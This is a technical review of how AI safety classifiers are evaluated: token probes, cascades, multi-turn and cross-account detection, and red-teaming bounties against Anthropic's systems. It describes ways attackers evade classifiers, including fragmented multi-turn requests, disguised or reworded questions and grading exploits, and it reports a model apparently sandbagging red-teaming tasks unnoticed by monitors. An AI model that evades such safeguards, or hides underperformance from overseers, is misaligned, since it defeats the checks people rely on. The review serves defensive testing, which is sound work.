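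Averaging over all tokens causes the opposite problem, missed attacks. A simple probe that averaged this way flagged only 0.5% of long harmless prompts but missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the harmful ones. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. It flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts and missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. No threshold would have made either of the other two probes work well on both long and short prompts.

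Shifts in traffic can also make a classifier flag less than expected. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, about half as much. This difference strengthens their conclusion, since the exchange classifier resisted attacks better while refusing less.

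Operators can learn in advance how often a new classifier would refuse requests by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic did this for a month before reporting the 0.05% refusal rate of its later system. That rate includes any harmful exchanges that the classifier correctly flagged, but harm is rare enough that including them has little effect on the estimate of false alarms.

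### Two-stage cascades

Researchers call it a cascade when a cheap classifier passes some of the traffic to a stronger one, as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If s is the probe's score, the rule is:

- if s ≤ τ₁, pass the prompt
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, let a language model decide
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost. In their tests, a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at around a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash's wrong classifications began to replace correct ones from the probe.

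Anthropic's cascade has only one threshold for escalation, and the probe can't block anything by itself. When an exchange passes the threshold, a language model scores it too, and the system makes its decision on a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model score.

The scores here are the values before conversion to the range from 0 to 1. Averaging helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, the probe's scores agreed less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other. They tuned the weights for each pair of classifiers on the same attacks they used to measure the benefit, which slightly overstates it, but equal weights did almost as well.

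The savings follow from a simple sum. If checking an exchange costs c₁ with the cheap classifier and c₂ with the strong one, and the cheap one escalates a share e, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂.

Anthropic's first cascade used a small language model that needed about a third as much compute as the strong one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the strong model's compute, c₂, set to 1, the cascade's average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small model accounts for 77% of it. Escalating less would have saved little, so Anthropic replaced the small model with a probe, which uses almost no compute. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's. Relative to the compute used by Anthropic's original pair of classifiers, the single exchange classifier used 150%, the first cascade 28% and the probe cascade 3.5%.

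In a million exchanges, then, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. Nearly all of the escalations can be false alarms without causing many wrong refusals, because the final decision filters them out. But nothing checks the exchanges the probe lets through, so any attack it misses goes undetected. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the system then flags 97% of those, the cascade catches 95%, and a better language model could raise that to at most 98%.

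Testers therefore need to measure the small classifier's misses separately, and on unfamiliar attacks. For its first cascade, Anthropic set the escalation threshold so that the small classifier would flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's earlier testing, but a new kind of attack may score much lower, as most harmful prompts from new sources did with LightGBM. Checking a random sample of the exchanges that the small classifier passed is unlikely to reveal these misses, because if 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain about one at most. It's more efficient to run the held-out attacks and the rewritten halves of matched pairs through the small classifier alone and count how many it escalates.

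## Testing multi-turn and long conversations

Suppose someone asks a chatbot where a certain woman works, then when the office closes, then which station is nearest, then what she looks like. Each question is ordinary, but together the answers would let a stranger wait for her. A classifier that scores one message at a time can't detect this, however well it is trained, because it has to give "When does the office close?" the same score here as in a conversation about delivering a parcel.

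Some multi-turn attacks are easier to detect than the fragmented request above. In an escalation, the user starts with harmless questions and ends with an openly harmful one. A single-message classifier can catch that last message, though the guarded model may have already revealed some sensitive information. In a fragmented request, no message is openly harmful. Other attempts use references, such as "do the same for the second one", that can't be understood without the earlier messages. Testers should score these types separately, because a classifier can do well on escalations without combining information across messages.

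### Four ways to read a conversation

| Design | What the classifier reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | The newest message | Misses fragmented requests and references |
| Sliding window | The last few messages | Forgets everything before the window |
| Whole transcript | Everything so far | Costs more as the conversation grows, and may overlook a short harmful passage |
| Running risk score | The newest message and a total carried over from earlier ones | Remembers how suspicious earlier messages were, but not what they said |

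In a conversation of 50 messages with 200 tokens each, a classifier that reread the whole transcript after every message would read 255,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if it read each message once, unless it could reuse its earlier computation. An operator could use a cascade, in which the full transcript is read only if a classifier that uses less compute escalates the conversation, but a request split across messages may never score high enough to be escalated.

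A running risk score is much cheaper. One simple version reduces the previous total by a fifth and adds the score of the new message:

Rₜ = 0.8 × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Here sₜ is the score of message t, and the classifier flags the conversation once R passes 0.9. The table compares an invented attack with a conversation in which a harmless specialist asks questions that all sound slightly risky.

| Turn | Attack: message score | Attack: total | Specialist: message score | Specialist: total |
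|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 (flagged) | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 5 | | | 0.30 | 1.01 (flagged) |

The running score catches the attack at turn 4, although no message scores above 0.40, but it also flags the specialist at turn 5. The specialist's total rises towards 0.3 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.5. With these settings, anyone whose messages steadily score above 0.18 will be flagged if the conversation lasts long enough.

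Faster decay solves this particular case. If the total halves at each turn and the threshold is 0.65, the attack still triggers a flag at turn 4 with a total of 0.675, while the specialist's total never passes 0.6. However, a fragmented request whose pieces each score 0.3 produces the same totals as the specialist. No choice of decay or threshold can separate the two, because they differ in content, which the running total doesn't record.

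False alarms also build up in any design that gives a new verdict after every message. If a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, it flags

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

of harmless 50-message conversations. Keeping the rate at 0.1% per conversation would require a rate of about 0.002% per message. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in conversations on sensitive topics, so fewer conversations are affected, but the people in them get flagged repeatedly. A tester should therefore report the false positive rate per conversation, along with how long the conversations were.

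Single-message tests also lack a measure of time to detection, the number of messages between the start of the harmful pattern and the first flag. This measure matters because a classifier with perfect recall would still prevent very little if it flagged every attack one message after the guarded model had answered.

### The Gemini probes on long and multi-turn prompts

Kramár and colleagues are unusually clear about which kinds of prompt they trained their probes on. The training data included harmful and harmless multi-turn conversations, but long prompts, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks appeared only in the test. Even the kinds of prompt used in training differed somewhat in the test, since the ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding.

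Only 41 of a listed total of 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. A language model wrote the multi-turn test conversations, in which the user moves from ambiguous security questions to explicitly malicious ones. These escalating conversations provide little evidence of how the classifiers would handle fragmented requests.

The table shows error rates for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and six probes.

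| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 63.3% | 8.2% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, running average | 5.4% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
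| Attention | 35.9% | 3.3% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 29.3% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 26.3% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Found by automated search | 32.1% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |

The study's automated red-teaming set consists of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote and embedded in stories. Gemini wrote each one in a single attempt, without feedback on whether earlier attempts had worked. The researchers also tried a method that used such feedback, but found it no better.

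Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 4 and each harmless one a score of −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. If 50 of a prompt's 200 tokens are harmful, the average is (200 − 150) / 200 = 0.25, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is almost −1, about the same as for a harmless prompt, so the probe doesn't flag it.

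An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but in a long enough prompt the harmless tokens still outweigh them. If each harmful token counts a thousand times as much as a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens carry nearly all the weight in the short prompt but only about 5% in the long one. This fits the results, in which the attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

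The selected probe's ten-token windows avoid this dilution. In an automated search, a language model repeatedly modified the probe's program and kept the versions that scored well. The best of the roughly 2,500 designs it tried also picked out the highest-scoring tokens. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked too, but multiplied the cost of training by 22 because the activations no longer fit in memory.

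This part of the result is convincing because the probes couldn't succeed by recognising short requests that matched their training data. The researchers removed the 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks that contained such requests from the test pool. However, the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether long and multi-turn prompts were among the data used to set the thresholds. If they were, the test was somewhat easier than described.

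The new designs helped much less with multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of them, compared with 36% for the plain attention probe, but it also flagged more harmless conversations. The percentages imply that there were only 61 harmless conversations, of which the selected probe flagged seven and the attention probe two. The 95% interval for seven out of 61 is about 6% to 22%, so it isn't clear whether the selected probe is better at distinguishing attacks from harmless conversations or just flags more of both.

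The linear probe with a running average shows the most extreme form of this trade-off. It updates a running score at every token and uses the highest value. It caught 95% of multi-turn attacks but also flagged 46 of the 61 harmless conversations. Without harmless security conversations in the test set, it would have looked like the best multi-turn detector in the table.

Rewritten attacks also remained a problem, and the selected probe missed twice as many as Flash did. More varied training might help with both these and multi-turn attacks, and 41 examples leaves a lot of room for improvement. All these classifiers read only the user's messages, so the study doesn't show whether a probe could stop a harmful answer partway through.

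### Classifiers trained on whole transcripts

Tony Wang, John Hughes and colleagues tried an early version of this approach in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024). Their only goal was to stop a model from helping someone make a bomb. Their transcript classifier outperformed safety training, adversarial training and ordinary input and output classifiers, but some attacks still got past it.

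In a much larger effort from the security company Zscaler, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe a two-level detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. A small language model turns each message into an embedding that summarises it. A second network processes these embeddings in order and can refer back to individual words. This avoids comparing every word in the conversation with every other word.

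The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, 49% of which were jailbreaks. They tested it on 14,038 conversations, of which 8,182 were harmless, including some they had designed to resemble attacks.

| Classifier | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three verdicts | 37.0% | 3.2% |
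| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Trained, average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Trained, full two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Giving Llama the whole conversation hardly helped. The two Llama rows use different instructions, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a classifier can receive all the evidence and still fail to combine it. Averaging the message summaries lowered recall by 16.5 points compared with the full detector. This is the same dilution problem the probes had, but across messages instead of tokens.

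The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks. The training and test sets took harmless conversations from the same four public collections, and both contained synthetic attacks of the same types, such as a single harmful message inserted late in an ordinary conversation. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing user message with a training conversation, but this wouldn't catch paraphrases. The test is probably closer to a random split than to the out-of-distribution test they describe, and a random split favours a detector trained on the same sources over a general-purpose model.

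Fragmented requests make up only 2,095 of the 48,339 jailbreaks in the training set, about 4%. Half of the jailbreaks are requests with a legitimate-sounding disguise. Recall on the attacks that most need a transcript classifier could therefore be much lower than the overall 92%. Holding out each attack type in turn would better show how the detector handles new types.

A training conversation is labelled a jailbreak only if the assistant gave harmful content, but in use the detector decides before seeing the last answer. Two conversations with the same user messages can therefore get opposite labels if one model refused and the other didn't.

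The 2.8% false positive rate is also based on a single verdict per conversation, so an operator who ran the detector after every message would probably see a higher rate. The detector keeps only the last 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, so it never reads the beginning of the longest conversations in the test set, which run to 102 turns. Testers should check separately how it handles conversations and messages that exceed these limits.

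### Shorter and more varied training examples

To reduce computation, Kim's Defensive M2S drops the assistant's answers and puts the user's messages in a list, which shortens a typical conversation from over 3,000 tokens to about 175. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations in this form, using three list formats, and compared them with versions trained on full conversations. The table shows the share of attacks each version caught in SafeDialBench, a public collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, averaged over three training runs.

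| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | List written as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim presents Qwen3Guard's 93.8% as the main result. But replacing the bullets with numbers lowers it by 60 points, even though the messages are identical, so the model has evidently learned something about the formatting. Training on all three formats at once didn't fix this, and Qwen3Guard then caught only about 30% in each.

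There is also no false positive rate for SafeDialBench, but there is one for a smaller test with 93 harmless conversations. On the smaller test, Llama Guard caught 98% of attacks from bulleted lists and flagged about 1% of harmless conversations. On SafeDialBench, it caught 24% with the same format, so someone who had used only the smaller test would have badly overestimated how many attacks it catches.

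Qwen3Guard caught exactly 54.9% of attacks in all three training runs on full conversations, which is odd because different random starts usually produce slightly different models. The training may have had almost no effect, which would make the improvement from compression look larger than it is.

The savings in training tokens are easier to believe. Training used about 169,000 tokens instead of 15.7 million, partly because Kim no longer had to generate an assistant's answers to prewritten attacks. But without those answers, the classifier can't detect when the guarded model has started to comply, and it may lack the context to interpret the user's next message.

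*UniGuard* instead trains the classifier on several versions of the same case. A language model turned 1,000 prompts and responses from public safety datasets into multi-turn conversations and records of AI agents at work. Part of the training loss pulls the classifier's internal representations of the same case together and pushes those of different cases apart. This is meant to make the classifier treat a harmful request the same way whether it arrives in one message or over several.

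The resulting model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored on average 45 F1 points higher than the guard model it started from on three benchmarks of unfamiliar agent records and policies. It lost only 0.35 points on ordinary prompts and responses. None of the three benchmarks is a held-out set of multi-turn chats, so the gain doesn't show that the training helps with multi-turn attacks.

A developer can also train the guarded model to recognise these attacks itself. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, weigh a harmless explanation against a harmful one, and then decide whether to answer. Across seven multi-turn attack methods, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.4% against the best alternative defence and 74.9% against the original model. Five of the seven methods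 had also generated training conversations, though with different harmful requests. The improvement comes from the guarded model's own refusals, so it can't be credited to a separate classifier.

### A running-risk framework and what its tests reveal

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents a more elaborate running score that combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its starting topic, how much sensitive detail it has accumulated about each person or organisation, and whether the model is refusing less often. One version takes a weighted average of the signals. Another feeds them, along with features such as message length, into a small recurrent network that updates its internal state after each turn.

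The test used 1,200 synthetic conversations with eight user messages each. Half contain fragmented requests, gradual pressure on the model to comply, or piecemeal collection of personal information. The other half are harmless conversations designed to match them. For a second version of the test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates used to generate the conversations. The false positive rates below are per conversation, with thresholds set to catch about 90% of harmful conversations.

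| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, paraphrased | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the signals | 0.60 | 0.57 | 67% | 73% |
| Recurrent network | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.8% | 43% |
| Network trained to ignore the attack family | 0.92 | 0.92 | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

The recurrent network's near-perfect result depended heavily on the original wording. Penalising it for learning which family of attack a conversation belonged to made it more stable, but its 18% false alarm rate is still far too high for most uses. GPT-4o-mini made no errors on either version from the transcript alone, so the test is probably too easy to show what a good transcript classifier can do.

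The average time to detection is also hard to interpret. On average, the recurrent network first passed its threshold with 1.8 turns left in the conversation, and the second network with 3.7 turns left. But the second network flagged 29% of harmless conversations, and a detector that flags more readily tends to flag earlier. The paper elsewhere defines the measure differently, as the number of turns before the attack begins. It would be more useful to report the turn of the first flag relative to the first harmful answer, with the detectors set to the same false positive rate.

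In the conversations about personal information, names are a misleading cue. The harmless conversations mention real historical figures, such as Marie Curie, while the harmful ones mention invented people. The name-recognition tool found more names in the harmless conversations, so the signal for accumulated personal detail was higher there. When Mishra and colleagues left these conversations out of training, the recurrent network's AUC on them was 0.00, meaning it ranked every harmless conversation as more harmful than every harmful one.

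The researchers later expanded the test to five attack families and left one out of training at a time. The recurrent network's average AUC rose from 0.38 with two families in training to 0.63 with four, but its AUC was still below 0.5 for fragmented requests and personal information. The researchers sensibly don't claim that the detector works on new types of attack.

Results on ordinary conversations are even less reassuring. With five families, the more stable network flagged all 1,000 sampled conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of user-shared chats, at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The researchers recommend the higher threshold, but they chose it on the same 1,000 conversations, and a small change in traffic could push most ordinary conversations over it. The reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% as the threshold goes up, which is impossible if both figures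 come from the same scores.

The study uses CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, to warn that differences in the number of turns can inflate a classifier's score. All 750 multi-turn attacks in CoSafe have three user turns, and all 1,050 conversations in the comparison group have one, so a classifier that just counts turns gets an AUC of 1.0. The weighted average of signals scored 0.9999, but its AUC fell to 0.08 when the researchers compared the attacks with 132 harmless ShareGPT conversations that also had three user turns.

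CoSafe's comparison group isn't harmless either, since many of its conversations are direct attacks. In an early check, a threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary conversations. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect score on the synthetic test but an AUC of only 0.66 on CoSafe, perhaps because it recognised the direct attacks as harmful too.

Any multi-turn test can have this problem. A simple check is to score the conversations by number of turns alone, then by number of tokens alone, and report both AUCs beside the classifier's. If either is far from 0.5, the harmful and harmless conversations need to be matched for length. The Zscaler benchmark needs the same check because one of its attack sources consists entirely of five-turn conversations.

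To test classifiers on attacks written by people, the researchers combined the CoSafe attacks with 222 three-turn ShareGPT conversations. The recurrent network, trained only on synthetic conversations, had an AUC of 0.92. A small Qwen3Guard model reached 0.997, while a small Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.996 on the synthetic conversations to 0.70. Although the number of turns was matched, all the harmful conversations came from CoSafe and all the harmless ones from ShareGPT, so some of the separation may reflect differences in style.

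The threshold from the synthetic data didn't transfer either. With it, the recurrent network caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, despite its high AUC, and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations.

### Whether persistence wears a model down

A common reason for multi-turn testing is the idea that a model's resistance gradually weakens under pressure. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested this in *ADVERSA* by having a specially trained attacker model try five harmful tasks on each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with up to ten rounds per conversation. The same three models also scored every answer on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance, although three verdicts from other models would have been ideal.

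The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. The other 11 lasted all ten rounds, and the models tended to refuse more firmly as the conversations went on. In these conversations, how the attacker first presented the request mattered more than persistence.

This is weak evidence against erosion in general. If none of 11 conversations breaks down after the second round, the true rate could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. The attacker had also trained on single messages, and Owiredu-Ashley reports that it sometimes lost track of its goal in longer conversations or refused to attack. Its failure to wear the models down may therefore be due more to its own limitations than to the models' resistance. People may use later turns more effectively. The undercover GAO investigators, for example, succeeded only after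 improvising follow-up questions.

Testers should therefore record the turn at which each attack succeeds. If most succeed in the first message, the single-message classifier should be improved first, and a good score on a multi-turn test may have little to do with how well the classifier handles conversations.

### Requests split across conversations and accounts

The person asking about the woman's workplace could ask each question in a new conversation, or from a different account. Each transcript given to the classifier would then contain only one question, and the running score would start from zero each time. None of the test sets described above covers this, because each item is a single conversation.

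An operator can extend monitoring to the whole account. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level strategies as a complement to their probes, but don't test any. Account-level monitoring would probably help most against people who keep trying variations of an openly harmful request. In the earlier example of 50 attempts against a classifier that misses 2%, the attacker gets through once on average but is flagged about 49 times. Any one of those flags might be a mistake, but it's unlikely that all of them are.

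Acting on a single flag would be a mistake, though. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per conversation, about 18% of harmless users who have 200 conversations a month will be falsely flagged at least once that month. Requiring three flags would reduce that to about 0.1% if the errors were independent. But a biologist who triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger more, so account-level thresholds need testing on specialists, just as message-level ones do.

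Counting flags does little to catch a request split across conversations, because each piece may score too low to be flagged. A classifier would have to read several conversations together. Compression in the style of Defensive M2S could make this practical, since 100 conversations at about 175 tokens each come to 17,500 tokens, compared with over 300,000 for the full transcripts. It is still unclear whether a classifier could find a few related questions among months of unrelated ones. Keeping and analysing that much history would also reduce users' privacy.

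Requests split across separate accounts are harder still to detect, because the operator first has to work out that the accounts are linked. Payment details, network addresses or similar requests might show this, but people who share an office network may look like one person. If the attacker uses models from several companies, no single operator sees all the requests.

Testers can measure some of this with existing data by taking multi-turn attacks that a transcript classifier catches, placing each message in its own conversation among ordinary conversations, and counting how many attacks the account-level system still finds. The harmless comparison group should include researchers whose normal work involves as many related questions over the same period.

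## Testing with attackers who adapt

An attacker whose request gets blocked can reword it and try again. Held-out datasets, matched pairs and prewritten conversations don't test for this because they are static, meaning the tester sends a fixed set of prompts regardless of the results. In an adaptive test, attackers use the result of each attempt to plan the next.

A static test gives at best an upper bound on robustness, because a determined attacker who can retry could send every prompt in the fixed set and then try others. Even GPT-6 Astra's safe-response rate of 99.8% on OpenAI's most severe biology prompts leaves about one unsafe response in 500, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again.

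A test can use a language model to write its attacks without being adaptive. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call an attack static if a model rewrites the request without seeing the target's answer. They also count scripted follow-up messages as static. By that definition, Kramár and colleagues' automated red-teaming set was static.

### Setting up a red-teaming exercise

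Red teaming means paid or automated attempts to get past a safeguard to find its weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers the back-and-forth between human experts and the model a key element. Sharma and colleagues' January 2025 report on Anthropic's first bug bounty is a useful example because it describes most of the choices a tester has to make. Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers on its prompts and responses.

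The tester first chooses the target questions, because participants who chose their own would pick the easiest ones and their results couldn't be compared. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers wouldn't be hazardous in themselves. Participants answered the easiest question in over 30 reports and the hardest in four, so a different ten could have produced a very different result. The researchers recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

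Timm and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI used 360 questions, 72 in each of five domains. Half the questions state a harmful purpose fairly openly. For the other half, the harm had to lie in the information itself, so a question didn't qualify if deleting its stated purpose made it ordinary. Two experts rated each question in this half. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with legitimate ones.

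Next the tester needs a scoring rubric. In Anthropic's method, a version of the model without safety training answers each target question, and a language model turns the answers into a list of key facts. A grader counts how many of these facts appear in the answer a red teamer obtained, then compares the count with the unguarded model's average. If the unguarded model averages 8 facts out of 12, an answer with 5 would pass a threshold of half the unguarded detail but not a threshold of similar detail. This comparison also keeps red teamers from losing points for facts the model couldn't have supplied.

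Anthropic recruited participants through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. About 800 people applied, and the company invited 405 of them based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. Only about 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The number of people invited is therefore a poor measure of how much effort participants made.

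A bounty's payment rules affect what participants look for. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. An answer earned full credit if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had no financial reason to look for attacks that extracted more. If the bounty had paid only for complete success, participants might not have reported partial weaknesses.

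The tester also has to decide how much feedback to give. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and resubmit once. They also knew how the system was built. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous, since a typical user couldn't tell whether a technical answer was any good. But a trained chemist could judge the answers and keep improving an attack while the account stayed open.

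Without a record of how much effort attackers made, a lack of successful attacks might just mean that few people tried. Anthropic divided its usage logs into short periods, counted the periods in which each participant was active, and used participants' own reports of their hours to calibrate the result. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

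Finally, the tester should set a stopping rule before starting, such as a fixed number of queries or hours. Stopping at the first success tends to exaggerate the success rate. If one query in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 10% chance that the first success comes within 105 queries, and a tester who stopped at that success would estimate a rate at least nine times too high. Stopping after a week with few or no successes tends to make the estimate too low. Timm and colleagues avoided both problems by fixing the number of attacks in advance.

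If a language model does the attacking, the tester must also check that it is performing as well as it can. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on red-teaming work without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. One precaution is to run the automated attacker against an older system with known weaknesses. If it finds few of them, its failure to break the new system is little evidence that the new system is secure.

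### Results of Anthropic's first bounty

Participants submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five. Attackers can combine methods, so Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports. The most successful participant then had six answers at that level of detail.

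They didn't report the same total for groups of participants. But at least four reports contained half-detailed answers to even the hardest question, so a group that shared its methods could have obtained half-detailed answers to all ten questions.

One report at first seemed to answer everything, but only because a mistake in the deployment let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this, so red teamers should attack the system as it will be deployed.

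The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which would have made it unusable as a product. The bounty therefore shows how well classifiers can resist attack when the operator accepts a very high rate of false alarms. An improved version covering the same topics refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through even fewer of the bounty's prompts. However, participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody attacked the improved version during the bounty.

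In many of the best-scoring reports, participants took advantage of the grading. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which earned rubric points through length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. That is plausible for the long answers but less clear for the reworded questions, because if a harmless-looking question gets half of the hazardous detail, the classifier has missed an indirect request. An expert would have to read the answers to tell whether the classifier had failed or the grading had been too generous.

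Graders also miss real successes. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and compared those labels with their automated grader's. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real ones. These figures may overstate the grader's accuracy, because the team rechecked only the 84 responses where the grader and the human labels disagreed, which could raise the measured agreement but not lower it. Before the recheck, the miss rate was 28.5%.

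A miss rate that high can change which attacks count as universal. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 questions in a domain, or 54 questions. If an attack worked on all 72, the grader would credit it with about 55 on average. If the grader's misses were independent, the attack would reach the 54-question threshold only about two-thirds of the time.

### What each component added

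Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against four versions of the system to see how much each safeguard contributed. They counted a prompt as successful if the answer had at least half the detail the system would give without safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
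| Refusal training, prompt classifier and response classifier | 0.5% |

Only 16% of attacks succeeded against a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that the answers were no longer useful. Dividing each safeguard's raw success rate for attacks by that 16% therefore gives a better idea of what the safeguard stopped. Refusal training alone let through 14% of all attacks, which is about 88% of those that could have worked. The full system let through about 3% of those that could have worked.

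These shares are close to the 86% and under 5% in the researchers' separate test on chemical weapons. That test had already excluded prompts that failed against an unguarded model.

Rerunning old prompts is still a static test. The participants wrote these prompts for a system with both classifiers. Against refusal training alone, they could have asked more directly and would probably have succeeded far more than 14% of the time, so the table may understate how much the classifiers helped.

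### The exchange classifier's record

Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier because attackers had evaded the earlier pair of classifiers with scattered requests and substitute words. Such disguises can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these attacks to Claude Opus 4 as it answered difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

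Anthropic then ran bounties on four systems, one after another. The comparison of the first two used eight target questions. The table shows the number of serious vulnerabilities (more than five questions answered at half detail), with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
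| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals assume that discoveries are independent and arrive at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k discoveries is

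P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The interval for λ runs from 0.24, at which two or more discoveries would occur 2.5% of the time, to 7.22, at which two or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by 226 gives the exchange classifier's interval of about 0.001 to 0.032 discoveries per thousand queries.

This interval contains the whole interval for the older pair of classifiers. The exchange classifier could be many times harder to break, or no harder. If both systems had the same true rate and attackers made 15 discoveries in total, two or fewer would be against the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance. Anthropic would need more than two million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one true rate were half the other.

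The combined evidence is somewhat stronger. All three later systems classify the response together with the prompt, and attackers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three. If the true rate hadn't changed, they would find 8 or fewer only about 4.5% of the time. But Anthropic also changed the underlying models, and for the cascade it changed the questions and the way it paid participants, so the classifier design may not explain the whole difference.

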